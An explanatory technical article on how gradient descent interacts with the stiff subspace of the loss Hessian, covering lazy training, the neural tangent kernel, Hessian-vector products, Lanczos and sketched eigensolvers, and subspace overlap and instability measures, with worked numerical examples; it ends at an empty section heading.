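# Gradient descent and the stiff subspace of the Hessian: lazy training, early curvature, and overlap between the start and end of training

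## Loss curvature, stiff directions and linearised networks

Training a neural network means adjusting a large set of numbers, called parameters, until a measure of error, called the loss, is small. One can picture the loss as the height of a landscape with one horizontal dimension for each parameter. Partway through training, this landscape curves sharply upward along a handful of directions and is close to flat along nearly all the rest. The sharply curved directions span the stiff subspace, which papers also call the top, dominant or outlier subspace. The bulk subspace is everything at right angles to the stiff subspace.

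Two papers from December 2018 describe how training moves through such a landscape. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, reported that the gradient soon lies almost entirely in the stiff subspace, which changes little after that. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *A Note on Lazy Training in Supervised Differentiable Programming*, derived conditions under which a network trains like a linear function of its parameters. With squared-error loss, the curvature of such a network's loss stays nearly constant throughout training.

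### Gradient and Hessian

The vector θ holds a network's p parameters. For an input x, the network outputs f(θ, x), which in classification is a list of C scores, one per class. The loss L(θ) averages a penalty over N training examples. Under square loss, the penalty is half the squared difference between output and target. Under cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers, it is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class.

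The gradient g is the vector of the loss's p first derivatives. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent steps in the opposite direction, θ → θ − ηg, where η is the step size or learning rate. Full-batch gradient descent computes g from all N examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it at each step from a small random sample called a mini-batch. Practitioners nearly always use SGD or a variant of it, but much of the theory concerns the full-batch version, which has no sampling noise.

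The Hessian H is the p × p matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's p parameters. Because it is symmetric, it has p mutually perpendicular eigenvectors vᵢ with real eigenvalues λᵢ. A small move along vᵢ changes the gradient only along vᵢ, at the rate λᵢ, so λᵢ is the curvature in that direction. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. The stiff subspace is the span of the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, for some chosen k. The full matrix is hard to work with even for a small network, because 270,000 parameters give it about 73 billion entries.

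### Gradient descent on a quadratic loss

Suppose for a moment that the loss is exactly quadratic, so that H is the same everywhere, and let xᵢ be the displacement from the minimum along vᵢ. The gradient's component along vᵢ is λᵢxᵢ. One step of gradient descent therefore gives

xᵢ → xᵢ − ηλᵢxᵢ = (1 − ηλᵢ)xᵢ

and no other coordinate enters. Each eigen-direction evolves alone, and t steps multiply its displacement by (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ. If λᵢ lies between 0 and 1/η, the displacement shrinks steadily. Between 1/η and 2/η it changes sign at every step but still shrinks. Above 2/η the factor drops below −1, and the displacement swings from side to side with growing size. That is the stability limit: gradient descent with step size η cannot settle along a direction whose curvature exceeds 2/η. (Negative curvature is unstable at any step size, since the factor is then above 1.)

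Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* with a bowl whose two curvatures are 20 and 1. At η = 0.09, the curvature limit is 22.2, and each step multiplies the two displacements by −0.8 and 0.91, so both shrink towards zero. At η = 0.11, the limit falls to 18.2. The factor in the steep direction becomes −1.2, which enlarges that displacement about 38 times over twenty steps, while the gentle direction still converges. The steepest direction therefore caps the step size for all the others. With η just under the cap, each step covers only about 0.2% of the remaining distance in a direction with a thousandth of the curvature.

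A network's loss is not quadratic, but it has a quadratic approximation around any point, and the Hessian at that point determines whether gradient descent would be stable on that approximation. With step size η, it is unstable if the sharpness, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, exceeds 2/η. Cohen and colleagues found that in full-batch training the sharpness tends to climb to roughly 2/η and then hover there, while the loss keeps falling over the long run, though not at every step. They named this regime the edge of stability.

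The limit of 2/η applies to plain gradient descent. Momentum, which adds a decaying sum of earlier gradients to each step, changes the limit. For the common Polyak form with momentum parameter β, it is (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η at β = 0.9. Cohen and colleagues found that under SGD, which uses mini-batches, the sharpness did not settle at any fixed value. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (Lee and Lee, 2026) uses a general formula for the limit that covers optimisers that weight past gradients in a fixed pattern. In its experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, the sharpness matched the formula's limit at high learning rates, though with large batches of 4,096 images.

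### Where the word "stiff" comes from

λᵢxᵢ is the restoring force of a spring with spring constant λᵢ. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (Bauer, Bialek and colleagues, 2025) uses this picture for systems from fly embryos to neural networks. Large eigenvalues are stiff springs that hold a combination of parameters near its best value, and small ones are soft springs that let it vary.

The terms "stiff" and "sloppy" were used for models with many adjustable constants, fitted to experimental data, before they were applied to neural networks. *Strategic model reduction by analysing model sloppiness* (2022), a study of coral growth, traces them to Brown and Sethna in 2003. The fit of such a model depends strongly on a few stiff combinations of constants and hardly at all on many sloppy ones. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (2007) gives examples from cell signalling,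 circadian rhythms and quantum physics in which the curvatures span more than a factor of a million. Since the misfit grows with the square of the displacement, the constants must move over a thousand times further in the sloppiest direction than in the stiffest to worsen the fit by the same amount. Fitting a plane to data, by contrast, gives curvatures of about the same size in every direction.

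A stiff direction usually combines many parameters. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology* reports that the eigenvectors tend to mix many constants. Gur-Ari and colleagues found that the stiffest eigenvector of a small classifier had sizeable entries in every layer.

Stiff and sloppy directions are more clearly separated in classifiers than in the older examples. Curvatures in sloppy models are spaced fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so, as *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015) points out, no clear boundary separates stiff from sloppy. Any choice of k would be arbitrary. In classifiers, a small group of large positive eigenvalues stands apart from a mass of small ones, a discovery that Gur-Ari and colleagues credit to earlier work by Sagun and co-workers, including *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural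 Networks* (2017). The group has about as many members as there are classes, which is why k = C is the usual choice. Bauer and colleagues saw the same separation in a twenty-layer network with about 270,000 parameters that had learned CIFAR-10 perfectly. Below its handful of large eigenvalues, a long tail spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, much as in the older models. Most of the bulk is therefore very soft but not exactly flat, and there is no obvious limit to how soft it gets.

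### The two parts of the Hessian

To see where large curvatures come from, stack the network's outputs on all training examples into one vector z with NC entries. Let J be the NC × p matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the parameters. The chain rule gives the gradient as g = Jᵀe, where e is the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. Under square loss e is just the vector of errors divided by N. Differentiating once more, with the product rule, gives two terms:

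H = JᵀAJ + Σₘ eₘ∇²zₘ

Here A is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, and ∇²zₘ is the matrix of second derivatives of the m-th output with respect to the parameters. The first term, the Gauss–Newton part, uses only first derivatives of the network and has no negative eigenvalues under square loss or cross-entropy. The second term can have positive or negative eigenvalues, and it vanishes when the network fits its training data exactly, because e is then zero.

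A network with two parameters a and b, output ab and a single training example illustrates both parts of the Hessian. With a = 1, b = 2 and a target of 3, the error is −1 and J = (2, 1). The Gauss–Newton part has rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), with eigenvalues 5 and 0. The other part has zeros on its diagonal and −1 off it, with eigenvalues 1 and −1. Their sum has eigenvalues of about 4.3 and 0.7. As ab approaches 3, the second part shrinks to zero, leaving one stiff direction and one flat one. The gradient, (−2, −1), lies along the stiff eigenvector of the Gauss–Newton part, as it must when there is only one output to fit.

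Because the second part fades late in training, many authors drop it. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, argue that it matters because it is the only part of the Hessian that captures how J itself would change. In their experiments on image classifiers, a penalty on the length of the gradient improved test accuracy with one activation function and harmed it with another that behaves almost identically in ordinary training. They traced the difference to this part of the Hessian.

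The Gauss–Newton part has a twin. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the tangent kernel, the NC × NC matrix K = JJᵀ. Each entry is the inner product between the parameter gradients of two outputs, and it measures how far a training step taken to raise one output also raises the other. Suppose u is an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue μ > 0, so that JJᵀu = μu. Multiply both sides by Jᵀ:

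JᵀJ(Jᵀu) = μ(Jᵀu)

So Jᵀu is an eigenvector of JᵀJ with the same eigenvalue. It is nonzero because its squared length is μ times that of u. The same steps work in reverse. Under square loss, A is the identity matrix divided by N, so the Gauss–Newton part is JᵀJ/N and its nonzero eigenvalues are those of the kernel divided by N. A stiff direction is then a parameter change that strongly moves the outputs, in some pattern u across the training set. Under cross-entropy, A is not a multiple of the identity, and the Gauss–Newton part has the same nonzero eigenvalues as KA. The entries of A shrink as the network's predictions become confident, so curvature can fall late in training even while the kernel grows.

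This also accounts for some of the flat directions. JᵀJ has rank at most NC, so a network with p > NC parameters has at least p − NC directions with no Gauss–Newton curvature. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2019), in *The asymptotic spectrum of the Hessian of DNN throughout training*, make this count and show that in very wide networks the two parts of the Hessian barely interact, so its spectrum is in effect the two parts' spectra combined. The soft bulk in the network that Bauer and colleagues studied must have some other source, because that network has only 270,000 parameters, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten classes, which makes NC 500,000.

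### The linearised model

Replace the network by its first-order Taylor expansion around the initial parameters θ₀:

f_lin(θ, x) = f(θ₀, x) + ∇f(θ₀, x)·(θ − θ₀)

This linearised model is linear in the parameters but usually not in the input x, so it can still fit curved functions. Its J is constant and its second derivatives with respect to the parameters are zero, so the Hessian of its loss is just the Gauss–Newton term. Under square loss, the training loss is exactly quadratic, so the formula (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ holds exactly and the stiff subspace stays the same throughout training. Under cross-entropy, J is still fixed, but A changes with the predictions, so the stiff directions can turn somewhat. This difference matters because Gur-Ari and colleagues worked mostly with cross-entropy.

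Real networks come close to this model when they are very wide and their weights are scaled in a particular way. Jacot and colleagues proved in June 2018 that, with this scaling, the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide network stays constant during training. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) showed that a network of width n, trained with a small enough step size, stays within a distance of order 1/√n of the path its linearised model would take. Training is called lazy when the network stays this close to its linearised model until the run stops.

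### Four claims and how they come apart

Gur-Ari and colleagues found in their measurements that the gradient soon lies almost entirely in a stiff subspace of about C dimensions, and that this subspace, once formed, is mostly preserved. They inferred, more cautiously, that learning itself may happen inside the subspace. To first order, a gradient step lowers the loss by η‖g‖², so if the stiff component of the gradient accounts for nearly all of ‖g‖², a step using only that component should lower the loss nearly as much. They did not train a network that way, and they warned that doing so might change the spectrum or make the subspace move.

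The claim that wide networks barely leave their linearisation comes from research on lazy training. In December 2018, Chizat and Bach argued that the cause is the scale of the model's output, often set implicitly by the choice of initialisation, more than the number of parameters. They also doubted that most useful networks train lazily.

Alignment of the gradient with the stiff subspace does not imply that the subspace persists, since both could turn together at every step. Lazy training under square loss does imply persistence, but persistence does not imply lazy training, because a network could move far from its linearisation while the same few directions stayed stiff and grew stiffer. Lazy training does not imply alignment either. On a fixed quadratic with a small step size, the stiff components of the gradient die out first, which should leave the gradient pointing along soft directions.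 Gur-Ari and colleagues consider this argument and reply that the linear approximation behind it need not hold for that long.

Alignment with the stiff subspace also does not show that learning happens there, even when the subspace never moves. The earlier bowl with curvatures 20 and 1 gives an example when gradient descent starts one unit from the minimum in each direction and η = 0.1, exactly at the stability limit. The initial gradient is (20, 1), so 99.75% of its squared length is in the stiff direction. But the stiff coordinate only flips between 1 and −1, which does not lower the loss. The soft coordinate shrinks to 0.9 and then 0.81, so all the progress is in the soft direction. The first-order estimate of the drop in loss on the first step is 40.1, although the loss starts at only 10.5.

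Experiments on real networks have found a similar split. *BSFA* (2025) reports that training still lowers the loss when every update keeps only its bulk component. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) studies a setting where several machines train copies of a network and periodically average them. It finds that the full-batch gradient is strongly aligned with the stiff subspace, but most of the training progress comes from the bulk component of the updates.

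## How alignment and subspace overlap are measured

Alignment describes a single moment in training, while persistence compares two moments. Measuring either requires the top eigenvectors of the Hessian, which is far too large to store for most networks. Researchers avoid storing it by using only products of the Hessian and a vector, each of which takes little more computation than a gradient.

### Hessian-vector products

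*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) puts the Hessian of an image network with 22 million parameters at about 1.9 petabytes. The product of that Hessian with a vector v has only 22 million entries. In 1994 Barak Pearlmutter showed how to compute such a product exactly without forming the matrix. One computes the gradient g, takes its inner product with v, and differentiates the resulting number with respect to the parameters, treating v as a constant:

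Hv = ∇(g·v)

For example, a two-parameter network with output ab and target 3 has loss ½(ab − 3)² and gradient g = (ab − 3)(b, a). For v = (1, 0), the inner product g·v is (ab − 3)b. Its derivatives with respect to a and b are b² and 2ab − 3, which are the entries of the Hessian-vector product Hv. At a = 1 and b = 2, Hv = (4, 1), the first column of the Hessian.

A Hessian-vector product takes two backward passes through the network. Its memory use grows in proportion to the number of parameters p, not p², and its running time grows with the number of training examples. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports about 5 seconds per product on an Apple processor, for a network of 23 million parameters and a sample of 128 images. At that rate, one product over 50,000 images would take more than half an hour, which is why many measurements use a subsample of the data.

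Multiplying H by every unit vector would recover the whole matrix, one column at a time. For the 22-million-parameter network, *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* estimates that this would take months of GPU time, and the resulting matrix would be impossible to decompose. A method that works with a block of 64 vectors needs 5.6 gigabytes of memory. For very small networks, using the full matrix is still faster. With 4,611 parameters, decomposing it took 10 seconds, while the block method took 39.

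### Lanczos iteration

The simplest way to find a top eigenvector is to multiply a random vector by H repeatedly, rescaling it each time. Each multiplication scales the component along vᵢ by λᵢ, so the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value soon dominates. Orthogonal iteration does this with k vectors at once and makes them perpendicular again after every round. After t rounds, its error has shrunk roughly in proportion to |λₖ₊₁/λₖ|ᵗ. Reducing the error a hundredfold takes about 7 rounds if that ratio is 0.5 and about 44 if it is 0.9.

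Lanczos iteration converges faster because it uses the whole sequence v, Hv, H²v and so on, where orthogonal iteration keeps only the latest vectors. It builds a set of perpendicular unit vectors q₁, q₂, …, qₘ that span the sequence, repeating these steps:

1. Multiply the newest vector by the Hessian to get w = Hqⱼ.
2. Record αⱼ = qⱼ·w, then subtract from w its components along qⱼ and qⱼ₋₁.
3. Record the length βⱼ of what remains, and divide by it to get qⱼ₊₁.

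Subtracting two components is enough because the symmetry of H already makes w perpendicular to all the older vectors. The α values form the diagonal of a small m × m matrix T, and the β values form the two diagonals next to it. T equals QᵀHQ, where the columns of Q are the vectors qⱼ. Standard software computes the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of T almost instantly. If Ty = μy, then μ approximates an eigenvalue of H and Qy approximates the matching eigenvector.

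In Lanczos iteration, the eigenvalues at the two ends of the spectrum converge first, so the method suits finding stiff directions. Gur-Ari and colleagues used it to find their top eigenvectors. In practice, rounding errors gradually make the vectors qⱼ less perpendicular, and the method can then return several copies of one eigenvector. Careful implementations therefore make each new vector perpendicular to all the previous ones, which requires storing them. They also check that Hv − μv is close to zero, since a poorly converged eigenvector would look like a change in the subspace.

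### Sketching when k is large

Lanczos iteration works well for computing ten eigenvectors of the Hessian, but it becomes slow for hundreds because each Hessian-vector product depends on the previous one. In *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods*, Fernandez, Schneider and colleagues (2025) instead multiplied the Hessian by many random vectors independently, so the products can be computed in parallel on many machines.

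Each such product is a random mixture of eigenvectors, weighted by their eigenvalues, so n products, with n somewhat larger than the desired k, span nearly all of the stiff directions. Making the products perpendicular gives a basis Q. The algorithm, SEIGH, then estimates the n × n matrix QᵀHQ from the existing products and a further random batch, without multiplying H by Q. The eigenvectors of this small matrix, multiplied by Q, approximate those of H.

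With this method, Fernandez and colleagues computed more than 1,000 eigenpairs for networks of over 10 million parameters. Memory is the main limit, because it grows with both k and p. They estimate that storing 1,000 eigenpairs of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, takes roughly 50 gigabytes, the same as storing 100 eigenpairs of a network ten times larger. On a network of 7,030 parameters, where they could decompose the full Hessian, the sketched results closely matched the exact ones. Accuracy drops sharply for the last few eigenpairs, so n should be well above the k of interest. They acknowledge that the method still does not scale to contemporary network sizes.

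### Alignment

Once the top k eigenvectors are available, alignment takes only k inner products. The stiff component of the gradient is g_top = Σ(vᵢ·g)vᵢ, where the sum runs over those k eigenvectors, and alignment is its share of the gradient's squared length:

f_top = ‖g_top‖² / ‖g‖² = Σ(vᵢ·g)² / ‖g‖²

The value is 1 when the gradient lies wholly in the stiff subspace and 0 when it lies wholly in the bulk. For a gradient in a random direction, it would average k/p. Gur-Ari and colleagues trained with mini-batches but computed both g and H from the entire training set. Alignment computed from a mini-batch gradient is a different quantity because it includes the sampling noise.

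Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, use the unsquared ratio of lengths, ‖g_top‖/‖g‖. In one of their examples, the loss is ½(1000x² + y²) and the parameters are at (0.01, 0.5), so the gradient is (10, 0.5). They give the alignment as approximately 0.999, while the squared ratio is 0.9975. The two measures differ more at lower values. An unsquared ratio of 0.5 means that only a quarter of the gradient's squared length is in the stiff subspace. In their main experiments, Song and colleagues began to restrict the updates once a moving average of the unsquared ratio passed 0.95. This threshold is about 0.90 when squared, so up to a tenth of the gradient's squared length could still lie in the bulk.

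### A cheaper proxy for alignment

Computing eigenvectors throughout many training runs is expensive. For a wider survey of networks and training settings, Gur-Ari and colleagues used a proxy that takes a single Hessian-vector product:

proxy = gᵀHg / (‖g‖ ‖Hg‖)

The proxy is the cosine of the angle between g and Hg. To estimate its value for a gradient inside the stiff subspace, they used a vector whose component along each of the k eigenvectors is randomly +1 or −1. The proxy then equals Σλᵢ/√(kΣλᵢ²). They assumed evenly spaced eigenvalues, with λᵢ proportional to i. For large k, the two sums are about k²/2 and k³/3, which gives √(3/4) ≈ 0.87. The exact sums for k = 10 give 0.89. A random vector in the full parameter space should give a far lower value, which they confirmed numerically.

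If the bulk is exactly flat, multiplying the gradient by H removes its bulk component, so the proxy equals √f_top times the cosine of the angle between g_top and Hg_top. That cosine is at most 1, so the alignment f_top is at least the square of the proxy. For example, a proxy of 0.96 would guarantee an alignment of at least 0.92.

That guarantee disappears once the bulk has even slight curvature. Suppose g is an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue λ. Then Hg = λg, and

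gᵀHg / (‖g‖ ‖Hg‖) = λ‖g‖² / (λ‖g‖²) = 1

however small λ is. A gradient along a single, almost flat direction therefore gets a perfect score. Intermediate values are ambiguous too. In the bowl with curvatures 20 and 1, the gradient (1, 1) has an alignment of 0.5 with the steep direction, and the gradient (0.05, 1) has an alignment of only 0.0025. Both give a proxy of 0.74.

On a fixed quadratic loss with a small step size, the stiff components of the gradient die out first, so the proxy approaches 1 while alignment falls towards 0. For many of their classifiers, Gur-Ari and colleagues also plotted f_top directly, so the claim of alignment does not depend on the proxy. For their one regression task, fitting a noisy sine curve, they report a proxy of 0.99 but don't report alignment directly, and a gradient along a soft direction would be equally consistent with that value.

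### Subspace overlap

To compare the stiff subspaces at two checkpoints, collect the top k eigenvectors from each as the columns of two p × k matrices, V and V′. The matrices P = VVᵀ and P′ = V′V′ᵀ project any vector onto the two subspaces. Gur-Ari and colleagues define the overlap as

overlap = Tr(PP′)/k = (1/k) Σ‖Pv′ᵢ‖²

Each term of the sum is the fraction of a later eigenvector's squared length that lies in the earlier subspace. The overlap also equals the sum of the squared entries of the k × k matrix VᵀV′, divided by k, so computing it doesn't require forming the p × p projectors. For k = 10, this takes 100 inner products.

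The singular values of VᵀV′ are the cosines of the principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on up to the k-th. Overlap is the average of the squared cosines. Two planes in ordinary space that meet along a line at 60° have principal angles of 0° and 60°, so their overlap is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. Two planes in a larger space with both angles at about 38° have the same overlap, so we can't tell from the overlap alone whether one direction has turned a long way or all of them have turned a little.

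Overlap also doesn't measure movement inside the subspace. It stays at 1 if the ten stiff eigenvectors exchange places or rotate among themselves. Marjankowska, Modugno and Barucca therefore track individual eigenvectors in *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* (2026). They define displacement as the squared distance between an eigenvector at one time and its counterpart after a waiting time, divided by p. They vary both the starting time and the waiting time to distinguish eigenvectors that drift at a constant rate from ones that settle as training goes on. In small image classifiers, the displacement of the leading eigenvector levelled off below their random baseline under SGD but close to it under Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's step separately.

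The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so signs must be matched before computing displacement. Eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues are also very sensitive to small changes in the Hessian. In a 2 × 2 Hessian with 1.01 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the eigenvectors lie along the axes. Changing the two zeros to 0.01 turns the eigenvectors by about 32°, though they still span the same plane. A large displacement may therefore only reflect that two eigenvalues are nearly equal.

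Fernandez and colleagues compared overlap with other standard measures built from principal angles, rescaling each so 1 means identical subspaces. The last column of the table gives their averages for pairs of random subspaces with p = 2,048 and k/p = 0.2. The other two columns apply the same formulas to the tilted planes and to a ten-dimensional subspace with one direction replaced by a new, perpendicular one.

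| Measure | Built from | Angles of 0° and 60° | One of ten directions replaced | Random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | average squared cosine | 0.625 | 0.900 | 0.200 |
| Geodesic | root of summed squared angles | 0.529 | 0.684 | 0.245 |
| Projection, all angles | root of summed squared sines | 0.388 | 0.684 | 0.106 |
| Projection, largest angle | largest sine | 0.134 | 0 | 0 |
| Fubini–Study | product of cosines | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |

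The last two measures drop to zero if even one direction is lost, so they are of little use for high-dimensional subspaces that share only some directions. Fernandez and colleagues chose overlap because it averages over all the angles and has an exact formula for its value between random subspaces.

### What counts as a high overlap

The expected overlap between a fixed k-dimensional subspace and a random one is k/p. A random subspace is equally likely to point in any direction, so the average of its projector P′ is the identity matrix multiplied by k/p. Substituting this average for P′ in Tr(PP′)/k gives (k/p)·Tr(P)/k, which equals k/p because Tr(P) = k.

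The fully connected network that Gur-Ari and colleagues trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and ten outputs. Its three layers have 78,500, 10,100 and 1,010 weights and biases, for a total of 89,610 parameters. Chance overlap at k = 10 is therefore about 0.00011. An overlap of 0.1 is some 900 times that, but it still means that most of the subspace has changed. It could mean that one stiff direction in ten survived and the other nine vanished, or that all ten turned by about 72°.

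Two subspaces can also overlap more than chance simply because they come from networks with the same architecture and data. *Dissecting Hessian* (2020) examined the Hessian of one layer at a time, in networks trained from different random starting points. The parameters had no obvious similarity, but the top eigenspaces overlapped substantially, most of all when their dimension k was close to the layer's number of outputs m. The paper attributes this to the layer's average input, because the top m directions are close to those that change the weights into each output unit in proportion to that average. The average is identical at the first layer, where every network receives the same data. In later layers, the average inputs have no negative entries, which keeps them from pointing in very different directions. The explanation does not hold for the earlier layers of deeper networks.

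A substantial overlap between the start and end of one run may therefore come partly from the architecture and the data, rather than from anything training preserved. Comparing the start of one run with the end of another that began from a different random initialisation would measure this shared part. Marjankowska and colleagues move towards this comparison by using the average displacement between pairs of random initialisations of the same network as their baseline, instead of the displacement between random vectors.

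### Why consecutive checkpoints mislead

If a stiff direction turns by 1° at every step, always in the same plane, the overlap between consecutive steps is cos² 1° ≈ 0.9997, which looks like near-perfect stability. But after 90 steps it is perpendicular to its starting direction, so the overlap between the two is zero.

Liao and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix*, show that high overlap between neighbouring checkpoints is guaranteed when steps are small. If the third derivatives of the loss are bounded, then

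overlap ≥ 1 − c‖θ − θ′‖²

where θ and θ′ are the parameters at the two checkpoints. The constant c depends on k, on that bound and on the gap between the k-th eigenvalue and the next. Halving the step size roughly halves the distance between neighbouring checkpoints, so the largest possible loss of overlap falls by a factor of four. Anyone can push the overlap as close to 1 as they like by choosing a small enough step size.

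Their remedy is an instability metric that divides the change in the subspace by the distance the parameters have moved:

instability = √(1 − overlap) / ‖θ − θ′‖

If the 1° turn came from a step of length 0.01, the instability is sin 1° / 0.01 ≈ 1.75. With steps a tenth as long, each turn is 0.1° and the overlap rises to 0.999997, but the instability is still 1.75. However, the numerator of the instability is never above 1, so a large enough movement of the parameters makes the instability small however much the subspace turns. Liao and Kyrillidis therefore call a subspace stable only if the overlap is close to 1 and the instability is low.

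They tested three small classifiers, all trained with plain SGD and cross-entropy loss, with four runs of each:

- a fully connected network on 10,000 MNIST images, with a checkpoint every 100 steps;
- a convolutional network with two convolutional layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a checkpoint every 300 steps;
- a convolutional network with three such layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, also with a checkpoint every 300 steps, and with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using statistics of each mini-batch.

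All three tasks have C = 10 classes, and the tests covered k = 5, 9, 10, 15 and 20. In the first two networks, overlap between neighbouring checkpoints was almost perfect for every k except k = 5 in the two-layer convolutional network, but only k = C − 1 = 9 also had consistently low instability. In the network with batch normalisation, the stiff subspace failed to stabilise even though overlap between neighbouring checkpoints stayed close to 1, so this overlap alone is not enough to show that the subspace is stable.

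Comparing instability between values of k within one network is more reliable than comparing it between networks. Instability is a rate per unit of parameter distance, so it depends on how large the weights are, and it has no natural threshold for "low". Batch normalisation makes this worse, because doubling all the weights and biases of a convolutional layer that feeds into it doubles distances in those parameters but leaves the network's output practically unchanged.

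Low instability limits how much of the initial subspace can be lost by the end of training, but the limit weakens over a longer path because small changes can add up. The quantity √(1 − overlap) is a true distance between subspaces, so its value between the first and last checkpoints cannot exceed the sum of its values over all the intervals. If the instability never rises above 0.01 and the distances between successive checkpoints in parameter space add up to 50, that sum is at most 0.5, and the overlap between start and end is at least 0.75. If the path is twice as long, the lower bound on the overlap falls to zero.

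### Choices in comparing the start and end of training

A direct comparison of the first and last Hessians avoids the problem of small steps, but its result depends on several decisions.

The choice of reference step matters because the group of large eigenvalues may not yet have formed at initialisation. Gur-Ari and colleagues report substantial long-term overlap for reference steps after about step 100, so their result applies to the subspace early in training rather than at initialisation. Testing whether training preserves the curvature of the untrained network requires a reference at step 0. In their smallest experiment, Fernandez and colleagues avoid choosing a single reference by computing the Hessian every five steps and showing the overlap for all pairs up to step 250.

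The choice of k determines which changes affect the measured overlap. If k is smaller than the number of large eigenvalues, directions can enter and leave the chosen subspace while still belonging to the group with large eigenvalues. If k is larger, the extra directions come from the bulk. Setting k = C can include one bulk direction, so C − 1 is often the better choice. Some authors, including Fernandez and colleagues, rank eigenvalues by absolute size, while others rank them by value, with negative ones last. The two rankings can select different directions when the Hessian has large negative eigenvalues.

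For language models, C is the vocabulary size. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) studied a 168-million-parameter model with a deliberately small vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, and found that the number of large eigenvalues depends on the vocabulary size. Each eigenvector has one entry per parameter, so storing 8,192 of them in 32-bit precision would take about 5.5 terabytes for each checkpoint.

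A clear gap between the k-th eigenvalue and the next makes the subspace well defined. In the 2 × 2 example with curvatures of 1.01 and 1, changing the off-diagonal entries to 0.01 reduces the overlap at k = 1 to 0.72. With curvatures of 20 and 1, the same change turns the eigenvectors by only 0.03° and leaves the overlap almost exactly 1. A report of low overlap should therefore include the k-th and (k+1)-th eigenvalues at both checkpoints.

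The Hessian also depends on the data used to compute it. If the Hessians at the two checkpoints are computed on different samples, sampling noise lowers the overlap even when the parameters have not moved. For their small MNIST network, Fernandez and colleagues used a fixed sample of 500 images, 50 per class, and the training and test Hessians behaved similarly. For two larger datasets, they used only test images, because random distortions of the training images would have changed the training Hessian from one evaluation to the next.

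Under cross-entropy, the stiff subspace can turn even in a linearised model, so a change in the subspace doesn't by itself rule out lazy training. Square loss, which Song and colleagues use for their main experiments, avoids this problem. Overlap can be measured with the full Hessian or only its Gauss–Newton part, and the two can differ considerably at initialisation, when errors are large. Meterez and colleagues keep only the Gauss–Newton part in their quadratic model of the loss, to rule out negative curvature. The cleanest test of lazy training uses the Gauss–Newton part under square loss, because an exactly linear model would then give an overlap of 1 between any two steps.

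## What measurements of ordinary training runs show

### The Hessian before the first step

An untrained network has random weights, so any stiff directions in its loss come from the architecture, the data and the scale of those weights. In *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization*, Vysogorets, Dawid and Kempe (2024) worked out how multiplying all the initial weights by a factor α changes the two parts of the Hessian. Their analysis covers L-layer networks whose outputs are then multiplied by αᴸ, such as networks with no biases and ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero.

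First derivatives of the outputs scale as αᴸ⁻¹ and second derivatives as αᴸ⁻². The Gauss–Newton part multiplies two first derivatives, so for given predictions it scales as α²ᴸ⁻², while the other part scales as αᴸ⁻², giving a ratio of αᴸ. Halving the initial weights of a three-layer network therefore makes the Gauss–Newton part eight times smaller relative to the rest. Very large weights also shrink the Gauss–Newton part, because the network's random predictions become so confident that the matrix A goes to zero.

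The large positive eigenvalues come from the Gauss–Newton part, so they merge into the bulk at both extremes. In 2019, Fort and Scherlis named the range in between, where positive curvature predominates, the Goldilocks zone. Vysogorets and colleagues found that standard initialisation falls inside this zone for a fully connected network on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They measured curvature within random 50-dimensional subspaces, which reveals an excess of positive curvature but not the number of outliers. The zone depends more on the scale of the outputs than on the size of the weights. After the weights are multiplied by α, dividing the outputs by αᴸ before computing probabilities restores the original Hessian, apart from a factor of 1/α².

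Some networks have outlier eigenvalues at step 0. *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2023) examines one layer of a fully connected network before any training and finds a few large eigenvalues and many near zero. *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) reports that spectra at the start of training have no outliers, or fewer and smaller ones than later in training.

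In *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, Fort and Ganguli (2019) found a related structure in the gradients of individual class scores. Gradients of the same class score pointed in similar directions across images, even images of different classes, while gradients of different scores were nearly perpendicular. This held at initialisation and after training, across several datasets and architectures. An untrained network therefore already has roughly one shared direction per class that raises that class's score on most images. The finding does not show whether these directions are the same before and after training.

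### Outliers and bulk as training proceeds

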